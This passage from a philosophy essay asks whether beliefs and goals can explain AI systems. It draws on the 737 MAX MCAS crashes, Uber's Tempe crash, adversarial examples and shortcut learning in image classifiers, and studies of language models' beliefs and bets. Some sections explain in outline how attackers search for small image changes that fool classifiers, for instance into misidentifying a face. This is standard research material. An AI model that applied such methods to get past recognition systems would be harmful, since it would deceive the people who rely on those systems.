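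The claim that one "belief" can come from several designs holds up better. At one point in the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read −3. Suppose the threshold was 10 degrees (the real one varied with speed). Boeing's design, MCAS, using the left sensor, would push the nose down, and a rival design that used the higher reading would do the same. Both would "believe" that the wing was near a stall. A design that averaged the readings would get 7.5 degrees and do nothing. Boeing's two flight-control computers alternated between flights if the power stayed on. With the right-hand computer in charge, MCAS would have used the right sensor, which was working, and would not have pushed the nose down, while the rival would have pushed it down again. The shared belief explains what both designs would do on one flight, but it can't be used to predict what each would do on the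 next.

### A broken part and a bad design

Dennett recommends the physical stance when a part breaks, and the design stance only while everything works as designed. Günther and Kasirzadeh suspect that people need a design explanation whenever an artefact malfunctions because of a technical detail, but this treats as one two faults that Dennett's scheme distinguishes. The sensor feeding MCAS gave a wrong reading, which calls for a physical explanation. MCAS itself did not malfunction, because it carried out its program, but the program was bad. Its false "belief" resulted from both faults.

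The distinction matters for prevention. The day before the Lion Air crash, the engineer had tried to replace a faulty sensor. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX 8 crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in an online library of aviation safety, investigators again attributed the loss of control to a wrong angle-of-attack reading from a single source. The design of MCAS helps to explain both crashes, whereas the history of Lion Air's sensor can't explain a crash in a different aircraft. Together, the two crashes are better evidence for the argument from determination than the one crash that Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss.

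It also affected whom people held to account. KNKT investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. Euronews (2019) summarised its findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counted nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst but not the only cause. The committee's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, was blunter, telling reporters that Lion Air's staff had worked with the information they were given, and that everything pointed back to the manufacturer and how MCAS was approved. The Phnom Penh Post, which quoted him, also reported that in 2016 a Boeing test pilot had described MCAS in a simulator as "running rampant". Boeing's chief executive replied that new software would prevent the conditions that occurred in the accident.

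To judge Boeing, people need to know what its engineers believed as well as how the system worked. KNKT found, for example, that the five-second reset rested on the assumption that pilots would use the trim switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral. Here a design explanation leads to an intentional explanation of the designers, who really did have beliefs and goals.

### The test car in Tempe

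We can't conclude much about black boxes from MCAS, because people wrote its rules and other people could read them. Zerilli could accept everything said so far. He suggests as a rule of thumb that the simpler a decision system is, and so the less its workings resemble real deliberation, the deeper the explanation people should expect of it. By that rule, MCAS needs a full design explanation, but this doesn't show what kind of explanation a deep network needs.

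The death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a closer case. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The system used laser, radar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. Developers usually train such classifiers. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the labels in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

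| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
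| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor failure or other fault, so this case has no equivalent of the bad sensor. Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been. For a bicycle with no history, it predicted by default that the bicycle would continue along its lane, so it never predicted that she would walk in front of the car.

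When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It was travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

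At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and moving at about 20 metres a second. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A car that starts braking at once within those limits stops in about 42 metres. If the system had used the discarded history to predict her path correctly at that moment, the car could have stopped without any emergency manoeuvre.

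An intentional explanation predicts the system's behaviour poorly here. A driver who can't tell whether a shape ahead is a bicycle or a car still sees it crossing the road and slows down. Anyone who treated Uber's system as a rational agent would have expected it to do the same. Someone could say that the system forgot where the pedestrian had been whenever it changed its mind about what she was, but nobody would guess this without knowing the rule in the software. This makes Tempe a stronger example for Günther and Kasirzadeh than the one they chose.

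Yet the design explanation mostly covers the rules people wrote around the classifier and explains little about its labels. NTSB investigators wrote that the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian because its design did not consider jaywalkers. This explains the predicted paths better than the labels, since the investigators also found that the software could sometimes predict that someone it kept labelling a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It doesn't explain why the system labelled her a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact and "other" at 1.5 seconds. Uber made the system safer without answering that question. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften a collision. It also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking, which, in Volvo's simulations, would have avoided hitting her in 17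 of 20 variations of her path.

So the argument from determination holds for a system that contains a learned model, as long as the fault is in the readable parts. When the fault is in the model, people may be able to find it and trace it to the training examples without reading the weights, as with the classifier that used snow to identify wolves.

### Brains determine beliefs too

A person's brain and surroundings presumably determine what she believes, much as an algorithm's design and input determine any beliefs it has. If that alone made intentional explanations inadequate, the argument would wrongly imply that people's reasons are never enough to explain what they do.

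Günther and Kasirzadeh answer that design explanations do matter for people. Their example is a patient with coprolalia, a symptom of some neurological disorders that makes a person swear involuntarily. An observer could predict the swearing by attributing a desire to insult people. But the observer could predict just as much from the diagnosis, and the patient has no such desire, so the observer should cite the disorder. In fact, attributing the desire gives worse predictions than they suggest, because someone who wanted to insult people would choose her targets and wouldn't apologise afterwards.

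The example shows that reasons don't explain everything people do, but it is an odd parallel for MCAS, because MCAS acted just as its "belief" required, while the patient's words don't express her beliefs. MCAS is more like a traveller who misses her train because the station clock has stopped. People explain her lateness by what she believed and what was wrong with the clock, without mentioning her brain.

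The Tempe investigation is a better human example. The car had an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera showed that, while the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and that she looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. But the investigators also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They listed Uber's failure to guard against this complacency as a contributing factor, along with the company's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators. They explained her conduct partly by a general limitation of human attention, which is closer to a design explanation than to a reason. The 2019 article claims that nobody has ever required an explanation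 like this of human decision makers.

If human decisions sometimes need design explanations too, the double standard between people and algorithms seems to disappear. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that a practical difference remains, because people can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design more easily than a brain's. They add that this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide. They regard the higher standard for algorithms as a default, which might not hold if it kept useful but opaque algorithms from being used.

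The Tempe crash shows both differences. Uber could give investigators a playback of what its software had computed and could then rewrite the rules, while for the operator they had a recording of her eyes. It is less clear that deep networks are easier to inspect than people, since Zerilli holds that they are about as hard to follow as brains. They are still much easier to experiment on, because an engineer can run the same network on a thousand altered versions of one scene, while nobody can return a driver to the same moment. But this advantage doesn't especially favour design explanations, because such experiments also produce the short, predictive explanations that Zerilli defends.

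### What is still in dispute

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Zerilli accepts design explanations for malfunctions, and concedes that judging a decision requires a design explanation when an intentional one doesn't predict reliably. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept intentional explanations for chess computers and some other transparent systems. The two sides disagree about decisions in which nothing has visibly gone wrong.

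Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people have to examine the technical details even to find out whether a system malfunctioned. A woman who has been refused a loan can't tell whether the system malfunctioned in her case, and it may report no fault, as Uber's didn't. If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, Zerilli's exception for malfunctions has to cover ordinary decisions too, at least for whoever audits them. Zerilli could answer that testing the system from outside is often enough, as it was with the snow, but such tests find only the faults that the test cases trigger. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software still discarded an object's history whenever its label changed.

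## The argument from opacity

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument, which they call the argument from proper black boxes, concerns systems that have not malfunctioned. Some networks reach their answers through features that nobody can put into words, so nobody can say what such a network believes, even when its answer is correct. This is a stronger objection to Zerilli's position than the Lion Air crash, because he already accepts that malfunctions call for design explanations.

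The argument has seven steps:

1. The intentional stance applies to a system only if attributing beliefs and desires to it lets people predict its behaviour reliably, and better than they could otherwise.
2. To predict it in this way, they have to attribute the beliefs that govern its outputs.
3. They can attribute a belief only if they can say what the system believes.
4. The outputs of a proper black box depend on features whose content nobody can state.
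5. So nobody can attribute the beliefs that govern its outputs.
6. A simplified account in ordinary words may not match those features, and nobody can check whether it does, so it is no substitute.
7. So nobody can reliably predict a proper black box by attributing beliefs to it, and the intentional stance doesn't apply.

Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have to rely on design explanations for such systems, which would justify a double standard at least there.

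### A dog classifier with 1,200 inputs

Their example is a network that decides whether a photograph contains a dog. It takes in 1,200 numbers, each representing the colour of a pixel, and combines them into features. People can sometimes recognise a feature as an edge or a pattern of colour. But suppose that one of the decisive features is

φ = *x*₁⁷ × (1 / *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

No ordinary word stands for this quantity. The network might be right about nearly every photograph without having any belief that a person could report, such as that dogs have four legs. (The units of a real network mostly add rather than multiply, but several layers of them can produce blends that are just as hard to name.)

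Zerilli and colleagues describe a car insurer that explains a driver's score either by listing what influenced it or by saying what would have changed it. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that neither kind of message works here. A driver can understand that her age and night-time trips counted against her, but nobody can attribute a belief about dogs to the network from a message that φ counted strongly in favour of DOG.

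A message about changes is no better, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others. Suppose that every value lies between 0.1 and 1, and that the network answers DOG when φ is above 2. In one photograph all four values are 1, so φ is 1 and the answer is NO DOG. Halving *x*₂ multiplies φ by 8 and changes the answer to DOG. In a second photograph *x*₁ is 0.5 and the others are 1, so φ is about 0.008. Halving *x*₂ raises φ only to about 0.06, so the answer stays NO DOG. Someone might infer from the first photograph that the network believes a low second value indicates a dog. They would then wrongly expect halving *x*₂ to change the answer for the second photograph too.

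Explanations by example face the same difficulty, according to Günther and Kasirzadeh. Zerilli mentions a network that classifies a tumour as malignant because it looks like others the network has learned to classify as malignant. A doctor can compare the scans and see whether they look alike. But two photographs might resemble each other only in their value of φ, and a person who looked at both would find nothing in common.

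### A strategy for systems with unknown insides

The strongest objection is that people use the intentional stance precisely when they can't see how a system works. The chess player in Dennett's example predicts the program's move without reading its code, and people predicted one another's behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about neurons. Dennett, as quoted by Zerilli, calls the stance "well-nigh obligatory" once an artefact is complex enough. Opacity can't by itself be a reason to reject the stance if it is the usual reason for taking it.

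The objection targets step 2, which assumes that a successful prediction has to cite the beliefs that "govern" the outputs, as if each belief were an item inside the network that had to be translated. That is closer to Fodor's view of belief than to Dennett's, although step 1 comes from Dennett. Zerilli says in a footnote that the beliefs we attribute from the intentional stance aren't supposed to exist below the surface of behaviour. He thinks that what matters for judging a decision is whether the attribution makes prediction easier, not why it does.

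The inner features of AlphaGo's policy network are surely at least as obscure as φ, yet "it wants to win" is a short and useful description of AlphaGo's play. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept intentional explanations of "logic-based chess computers", but the readability of a chess program's code doesn't explain why the intentional stance works on it.

They could reply that a Go player can work out good moves from the rules, whereas nobody can work out what an agent guided by φ would do. That is true, but an observer of the dog classifier can more easily look at the photograph and predict DOG if it shows a dog. She attributes to the network the belief it ought to have, as Dennett recommends, and doesn't need φ. The reply succeeds only when the network's answer differs from what people see in the picture.

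### Three ways the stance can fail

The objection shows that opacity isn't enough to defeat the intentional stance, but the stance can still fail, and it can do so in three ways:

- **No rational pattern.** The system's behaviour doesn't fit any sensible set of beliefs and goals. The triangle that moved at random around Orseau and colleagues' grid is an example.
- **No statable content.** The behaviour follows a pattern, but people can't say what the system is responding to.
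- **No added prediction.** People can describe the system as a believer, but a design explanation predicts its behaviour just as well, as with the engineer's account of a thermostat.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is about content that people can't state. Their example doesn't quite illustrate it, because the formula for φ gives the content exactly. Someone who had the formula could say that the network believes φ is above 2, and would predict every answer that depends on φ. But she could make the same predictions by arithmetic, so "believes" would add nothing, as with the snow behind the wolves. Even after someone finds a hidden feature, then, the intentional stance may still fail, because it adds nothing to the predictions.

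### An invented dog detector

Take an invented detector, with made-up figures, that answers DOG or NO DOG. An observer predicts it from the intentional stance by the rule "It says dog when there is a dog", and NO DOG otherwise. She is right about 97 per cent of ordinary photographs. She is right about only 5 per cent of photographs that someone has altered in order to fool the detector, but these make up just 1 per cent of its inputs. Her overall success rate is

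0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.961

or about 96 per cent. A colleague uses a design explanation, "It was trained to reproduce people's labels." Since people label a photograph DOG when it shows a dog, he makes the same prediction every time and is also right about 96 per cent of the time.

The only one of Dennett's conditions that clearly fails is the requirement for predictive power that people wouldn't otherwise have. The condition of predictive success is mostly met, although one yes-or-no answer per photograph is far less behaviour than Dennett had in mind. The rationality condition holds for ordinary photographs but is doubtful for the altered ones, because Dennett's rules require a special explanation for each false belief, and a photograph that still plainly shows a dog contains nothing that would mislead a rational viewer.

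The intentional stance's failure to add predictive power does not depend on opacity. If the detector were a short list of readable rules with the same success rates, the observer and her colleague would still predict equally well.

Whether the altered photographs matter depends partly on who chooses the inputs. An error of 1 per cent is tolerable for someone sorting holiday pictures, and Dennett expects to lower the standard of rationality for people too, since they suffer from optical illusions. But an intruder trying to get past a camera can alter every picture it takes of him. If half of the inputs are altered, the observer's success rate falls to 51 per cent, and if all of them are, it falls to 5 per cent.

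The detector's behaviour on the altered photographs is predictable. Since it has only two answers, someone who knew which photographs were altered could predict the *wrong* answer for those and be right 95 per cent of the time. To know this, she would have to know that attackers make such pictures by searching for small changes that push a network's output in a chosen direction, which is knowledge about how the detector works. So the two short descriptions predict equally well on ordinary inputs, but a fuller design explanation predicts better than either on the rare altered ones.

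### Patterns that people can't see

Engineers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes the early cases. In one, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. In another, a man wore glasses with a printed pattern, and face-recognition software identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 per cent of the time.

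Researchers at first expected each such picture to exploit a quirk of one network. But pictures made to fool one network often fooled others, which sometimes even gave the same wrong label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an explanation. With the correct label *y* written as +1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most harmful small change δ that the rules allow:

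average of [ smallest value of *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose a classifier adds the score for an animal's visible outline to twice the score for a faint pattern in the pixels, and answers DOG if the total is positive. In one photograph, the outline scores 0.8 and the pattern 0.5, so the total is 1.8. A small alteration to the photograph lowers the outline's score to 0.6 but reverses the pattern's score to −0.5. The total is now −0.4, so the classifier answers NO DOG, though a person still sees the same dog.

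To test whether such patterns predict anything, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture until an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked mislabelled. In one version they chose each wrong label at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. They trained new classifiers on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

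| Training pictures | Correct on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | Correct on a restricted version of ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new classifiers scored far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, although their training pictures contained almost nothing visible that would have helped a person learn the categories. The helpful information was in the alterations, so the same faint patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the true labels there. These are real patterns in Dennett's sense, since they make the labels more predictable whether or not anyone can see them.

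This is much better evidence for step 4 than the formula for φ, because it shows that content people can't state can arise in ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a classifier that relies on such features can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

Buckner connects the finding to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so we can't tell from the observations alone which generalisation to trust. The observer of a dog detector has a similar problem. "It responds to dogs" and "it responds to a faint pattern that goes with dogs" make nearly the same predictions on ordinary photographs, but their predictions differ on the altered ones. A 1 per cent failure rate can therefore matter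 even when it hardly lowers the score, because it is evidence that the observer has attributed the wrong belief.

### Do the hidden patterns have a meaning?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some altered pictures don't exploit predictive features. It calls these cases adversarial bugs, which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. A bug has no hidden content to state, so the problem is the lack of a rational pattern rather than people's inability to describe one.

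Researchers also disagree about how intelligible the predictive features are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with patterns people recognise and may be easier to interpret than the altered pictures suggest. It argues that others are artefacts of the data with no such connection.

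People can sometimes predict even a network's strange answers. In a 2019 experiment by Zhou and Firestone, which Buckner describes, participants saw nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When asked to pick the label a computer would give, they chose correctly well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks track what things look like but cannot distinguish looking like an object from being one. A person could predict the labels by treating the network as a viewer who takes each picture to be what it looks like, so for these images the content can be at least partly stated.

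Buckner leaves open whether the hidden features are real aspects of the world or artefacts of the method. A lens flare in a photograph can help us work out where the sun was, but it comes from the camera and isn't part of the landscape. If the features are like lens flares, even someone who learned to interpret them might hesitate to say that they give the network beliefs about dogs.

### Shortcuts that people can describe

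Networks also depart from human categories in ways that are easy to describe. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in its training data but isn't what people wanted it to learn, such as the snow behind the wolves. Someone who finds the cue can state the network's "belief" and predict its mistakes.

The best-known shortcut in image classification is texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's surface, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that standard networks such as ResNet-50 typically classify by texture in 70 to 80 per cent of such conflicts. It therefore seems possible to attribute a simple belief to these networks, that an animal with elephant skin is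 an elephant.

Recent work has made that belief less certain. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual measure:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network sees 1,000 of these pictures and names the shape in 150, the texture in 450, and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 150/600, or 25 per cent, because the score excludes the 400 pictures in which the network followed neither cue. An observer who always predicted a texture answer would be right only 45 per cent of the time.

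The pictures have problems too. According to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), the "texture" in them also included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that seemed to follow texture may have been following those. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the texture from the background, without any change to the networks, raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

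For years, researchers used a plausible account of what these networks respond to, and they now disagree about whether it is correct. This gives some support to step 6, the claim that people can't easily check a simplified account. But the researchers found the problems by changing the pictures and observing how the networks' answers changed, without first reading the networks' features. Checking is therefore difficult, but not impossible as step 6 requires.

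### Robust classifiers in 2026

Developers can reduce the problem of altered photographs by adversarial training, in which they make the small changes to training photographs that most increase the network's error and train it to give the correct label anyway. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) studies four of the stronger classifiers trained in this way. The best of them was right 79.7 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs, and 62.3 per cent when an attacker could move each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255. The weakest scored 71.0 and 42.2 per cent. The 5 per cent in the invented example is therefore realistic only for a detector without this defence.

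Zerilli suggests in another footnote that a classifier may want to assign a category in a fuller sense than usual if it keeps its answer despite a contrary input that could have overridden it. By that standard, adversarial training gives a network something more like a desire. But the training targets only a limited range of changes, and someone who knows that range can predict where the network is likely to keep its answer without attributing a desire to it.

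Reznik and colleagues asked whether robust networks also draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the networks disagreed, where one might favour "golden retriever" and the other "lion". They made 1,008 such pictures and had 10 people choose between the two categories for each one. An individual's choice matched the majority of the other judges 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Each network matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed around it.

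That last average, taken over the four networks, had to be about 50 per cent because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person. The result still shows that no network stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a network that shared people's category boundaries would have agreed with them about 86 per cent of the time, and its rivals correspondingly less often.

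A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. More robust networks didn't agree with people significantly more often. Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2 per cent of the time, which suggests that they don't share another concept of a dog that an observer could learn once and apply to all of them.

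These pictures are deliberately unusual, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary photographs. They do show a difference between saying that a person sees a dog and saying that a network does. Nobody can state which features a person's visual system uses either, but other people's judgments are still a good guide to what that person will see in an odd picture. They are a poorer guide to the network's answer, even if developers have trained it to resist small alterations.

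### Is a proper black box permanent?

Günther and Kasirzadeh call a proper black box "ineliminably opaque", citing the philosopher Kathleen Creel for the idea. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel holds that complex computation will always keep some opacity. But she mainly argues that people shouldn't give up on transparency for that reason, because there are three kinds of transparency and people can often have one kind without the others.

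In Creel's terms, functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out, that is, the rules that lead from its inputs to its outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. The developers of a dog classifier know the algorithm that trained it and can follow each calculation, but they lack functional transparency about the rule that the network learned.

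Creel argues that LIME, the method that identified the snow, still gives functional transparency about one decision at a time, even though the network never builds the short list of factors that LIME reports.

Her other example concerns run transparency. Google researchers wanted to know what features a network used to recognise dumbbells. They started with random noise and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached, presumably because the training photographs had so often shown someone lifting the weights. The experiment let the researchers identify features that nobody could have identified before, even though the network's weights had not changed.

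Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "opacity" both for a property of a system and for the situation of the people trying to understand it. The dumbbell network was opaque in the second sense, and a new tool was enough to change that. Günther and Kasirzadeh seem to mean this second sense when they write that intentional explanations may be unavailable "until" researchers develop faithful methods. If so, whether a system is a proper black box depends on which methods exist at the time and, since circuit tracing works for only some prompts, on which output needs explaining.

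A permanent proper black box would need a feature with no description much shorter than the list of weights that compute it. Such features may exist, but Günther and Kasirzadeh don't give an example, since their φ can be written on one line.

Some opacity might remain even with better tools. Creel attributes part of it to the fact that the factors behind a machine's classification differ in kind from those that people count as reasons. If a bank's model rejected a loan applicant because her φ was too high, the bank could tell her the true cause, but she would have no idea how to argue with it.

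### What survives

The argument doesn't hold in general, because if the intentional stance failed for every system whose features nobody can read, it would fail for AlphaGo's network and for people.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. When an opaque model's output departs from every pattern that people can state, they can't explain that output by a belief until someone identifies what the model was responding to. This claim is about particular outputs rather than whole systems, and better tools can make it false. It applies to the panda image classified as a gibbon, and probably to many of the pictures for which robust networks' outputs differ from people's judgments, but not to the husky in the snow.

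On ordinary photographs, "it saw a dog" predicts a classifier's answer well, but so does the fact that developers trained it on people's labels. Günther and Kasirzadeh are therefore largely right that the intentional stance doesn't explain image classifiers, but mainly because the task is so narrow that attributing beliefs adds nothing, not because classifiers are opaque. Attributing beliefs would add just as little if anyone could understand how the classifier worked.

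Opacity also limits the design explanations recommended in place of intentional ones, since a list of layers and weights doesn't explain why the network classified an altered image of a panda as a gibbon. People can cite the training, which rewarded the network for using any signal that predicted the labels, and the attacker's search for a change that would exploit this. These facts explain why such errors are possible and how this one came about, but not what, if anything, the altered pixels have to do with gibbons.

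## Whether language models can be explained by beliefs and goals

A detector that answers only DOG or NO DOG gives an observer so little to predict that attributing beliefs to it adds nothing. Language models are at least as opaque as image classifiers, but people can ask them about almost anything, and about the same thing in many ways. A doctor might ask a model how likely a patient is to have kidney disease, whether the patient should have a test, and whether to accept a bet on the result. If one answer lets her predict the others, describing the model as thinking that the patient is probably ill gives her information that a single answer does not.

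People already predict what language models will do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who sees that Google's Gemini keeps making mistakes because it thinks the project uses a different packaging tool. The programmer corrects this belief in the next prompt and expects better code. Such cases are easy to collect, but they don't show how often the predictions fail.

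### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs and desires to language models predicts their actions. They start from, but don't defend, a definition of interpretationism by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

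They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, each model read the profile of a person from a US health survey and considered whether that person had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read the materials of a survey experiment and considered whether the average outcome was higher in one condition than in the other.

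Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts for each case. Three asked for the likelihood of the event as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen a patient. One of these asked only that question, while the other 12 added terms for the decision, worded in ways that ought to be equivalent. A prompt might tell the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, or say that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offer a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. The bet is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of disease, that is, when *p* is above 20 per cent. The study used four such thresholds, from 5 to 33.3 per cent.

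Their statistical model assumes that a language model has a single degree of belief *z* about each case, between 0 and 1, and that *z* lies behind all 16 answers. The assumption is easiest to read in terms of odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). For a yes-or-no question,

odds of answering yes = (odds of *z* / odds of *τ*)^β

Here *τ* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β, which must be positive, measures how sharply its answers change around that point. The researchers estimated both from one set of cases and tested the predictions on other cases.

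Suppose *τ* is 0.2 for a question, and *z* is 0.35 for one patient and 0.1 for another. If β is 2, the language model recommends screening the first patient 82 per cent of the time and the second 16 per cent of the time. If β is 0.3, the figures are 56 and 44 per cent, so knowing *z* barely helps an observer predict the recommendation.

For each new case, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three probability reports and used it to predict the decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. Their main measure is concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, counting only pairs on which a model gave different answers to a question. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

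The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and their scores broadly rose with general capability. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the answers depend on *z* more flexibly, brought no detectable improvement.

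In a harder test, the researchers predicted responses to a kind of question, or in a whole domain, that they had left out when fitting the statistical model. For instance, they might fit it to the thresholds and the costs, then predict the bets. These predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest language models but were clearly worse than before for weaker ones. This partly answers the worry about Dennett's lectern, whose belief and desire he chose to fit what it had already done, because here the observer had to specify beforehand how a belief would affect a bet.

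When the best models were asked for a probability, the single number they gave had more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief. Asking such a model what it thinks is therefore a good way to find out, at least when it has no reason in that situation to mislead. Wording also affected the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described in other terms. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

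### The missing rival

The study is a preprint, and it covers single decisions about a state of the world that either holds or doesn't, not conversations in which a model has to pursue an aim over many steps. The researchers kept only cases in which they could read a model's answers to all 16 prompts, which left 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the older models. The predictions concern what a model will answer, not whether the answer is true, so a model whose answers about kidney disease were coherent but false would score well.

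Smolin and Wilder also didn't compare their predictions with those of a design-level rival, which is a more serious gap for the dispute about explanation. Dennett requires that the intentional stance add predictive power. A rival could predict the model's recommendation directly from a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, without positing a belief. A few such facts might predict the model's advice on screening about as well as *z* does.

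The bank's loan model shows why the rival explanation matters. The model produces one estimate of each applicant's chance of default. If the bank read off the estimate and also compared it with several cut-offs, that one number would predict every answer, and the concordance would be perfect. An engineer would explain this by the formula, without mentioning belief.

But somebody designed the loan model to compute one score and apply a cut-off to it, whereas nobody wrote a score for kidney disease into a language model or programmed it to consult that score when someone offers a bet. Its answers to the 16 prompts could have been largely unrelated, and in the weakest models they nearly were. Someone who knows only that developers trained a model on text, and then for helpfulness, can't predict which patients it will recommend for screening. A formula fitted to medical facts might predict that,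 but it would be useless for a Werewolf transcript. Attributing a belief to a capable model is the shortest available explanation of why its answers fit together across such different cases. Whether it explains any one kind of case better than the best rival is still open.

### Bets against stated confidence

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable result. They treated the confidence they elicited from a model as its belief and checked whether the model acted accordingly. In one experiment, they asked seven models about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's odds and asked it to bet to get the best return.

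If a model assigns an event a 70 per cent chance and the market price implies 85 per cent, a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 85 cents but is worth only 70 cents by the model's estimate. The model should therefore bet against the event, even though its estimate is above 50 per cent. No model chose the right side more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the experiment, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the wrong side in most cases in some versions.

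The models could mostly do the task when they were given the belief. When they bet on a fair coin instead of a future event, six of the seven always chose the right side. Learning from the market's odds doesn't do much to explain bets on the wrong side either. It could rationally move a belief towards the market's figure but hardly past it, so it would better explain smaller bets.

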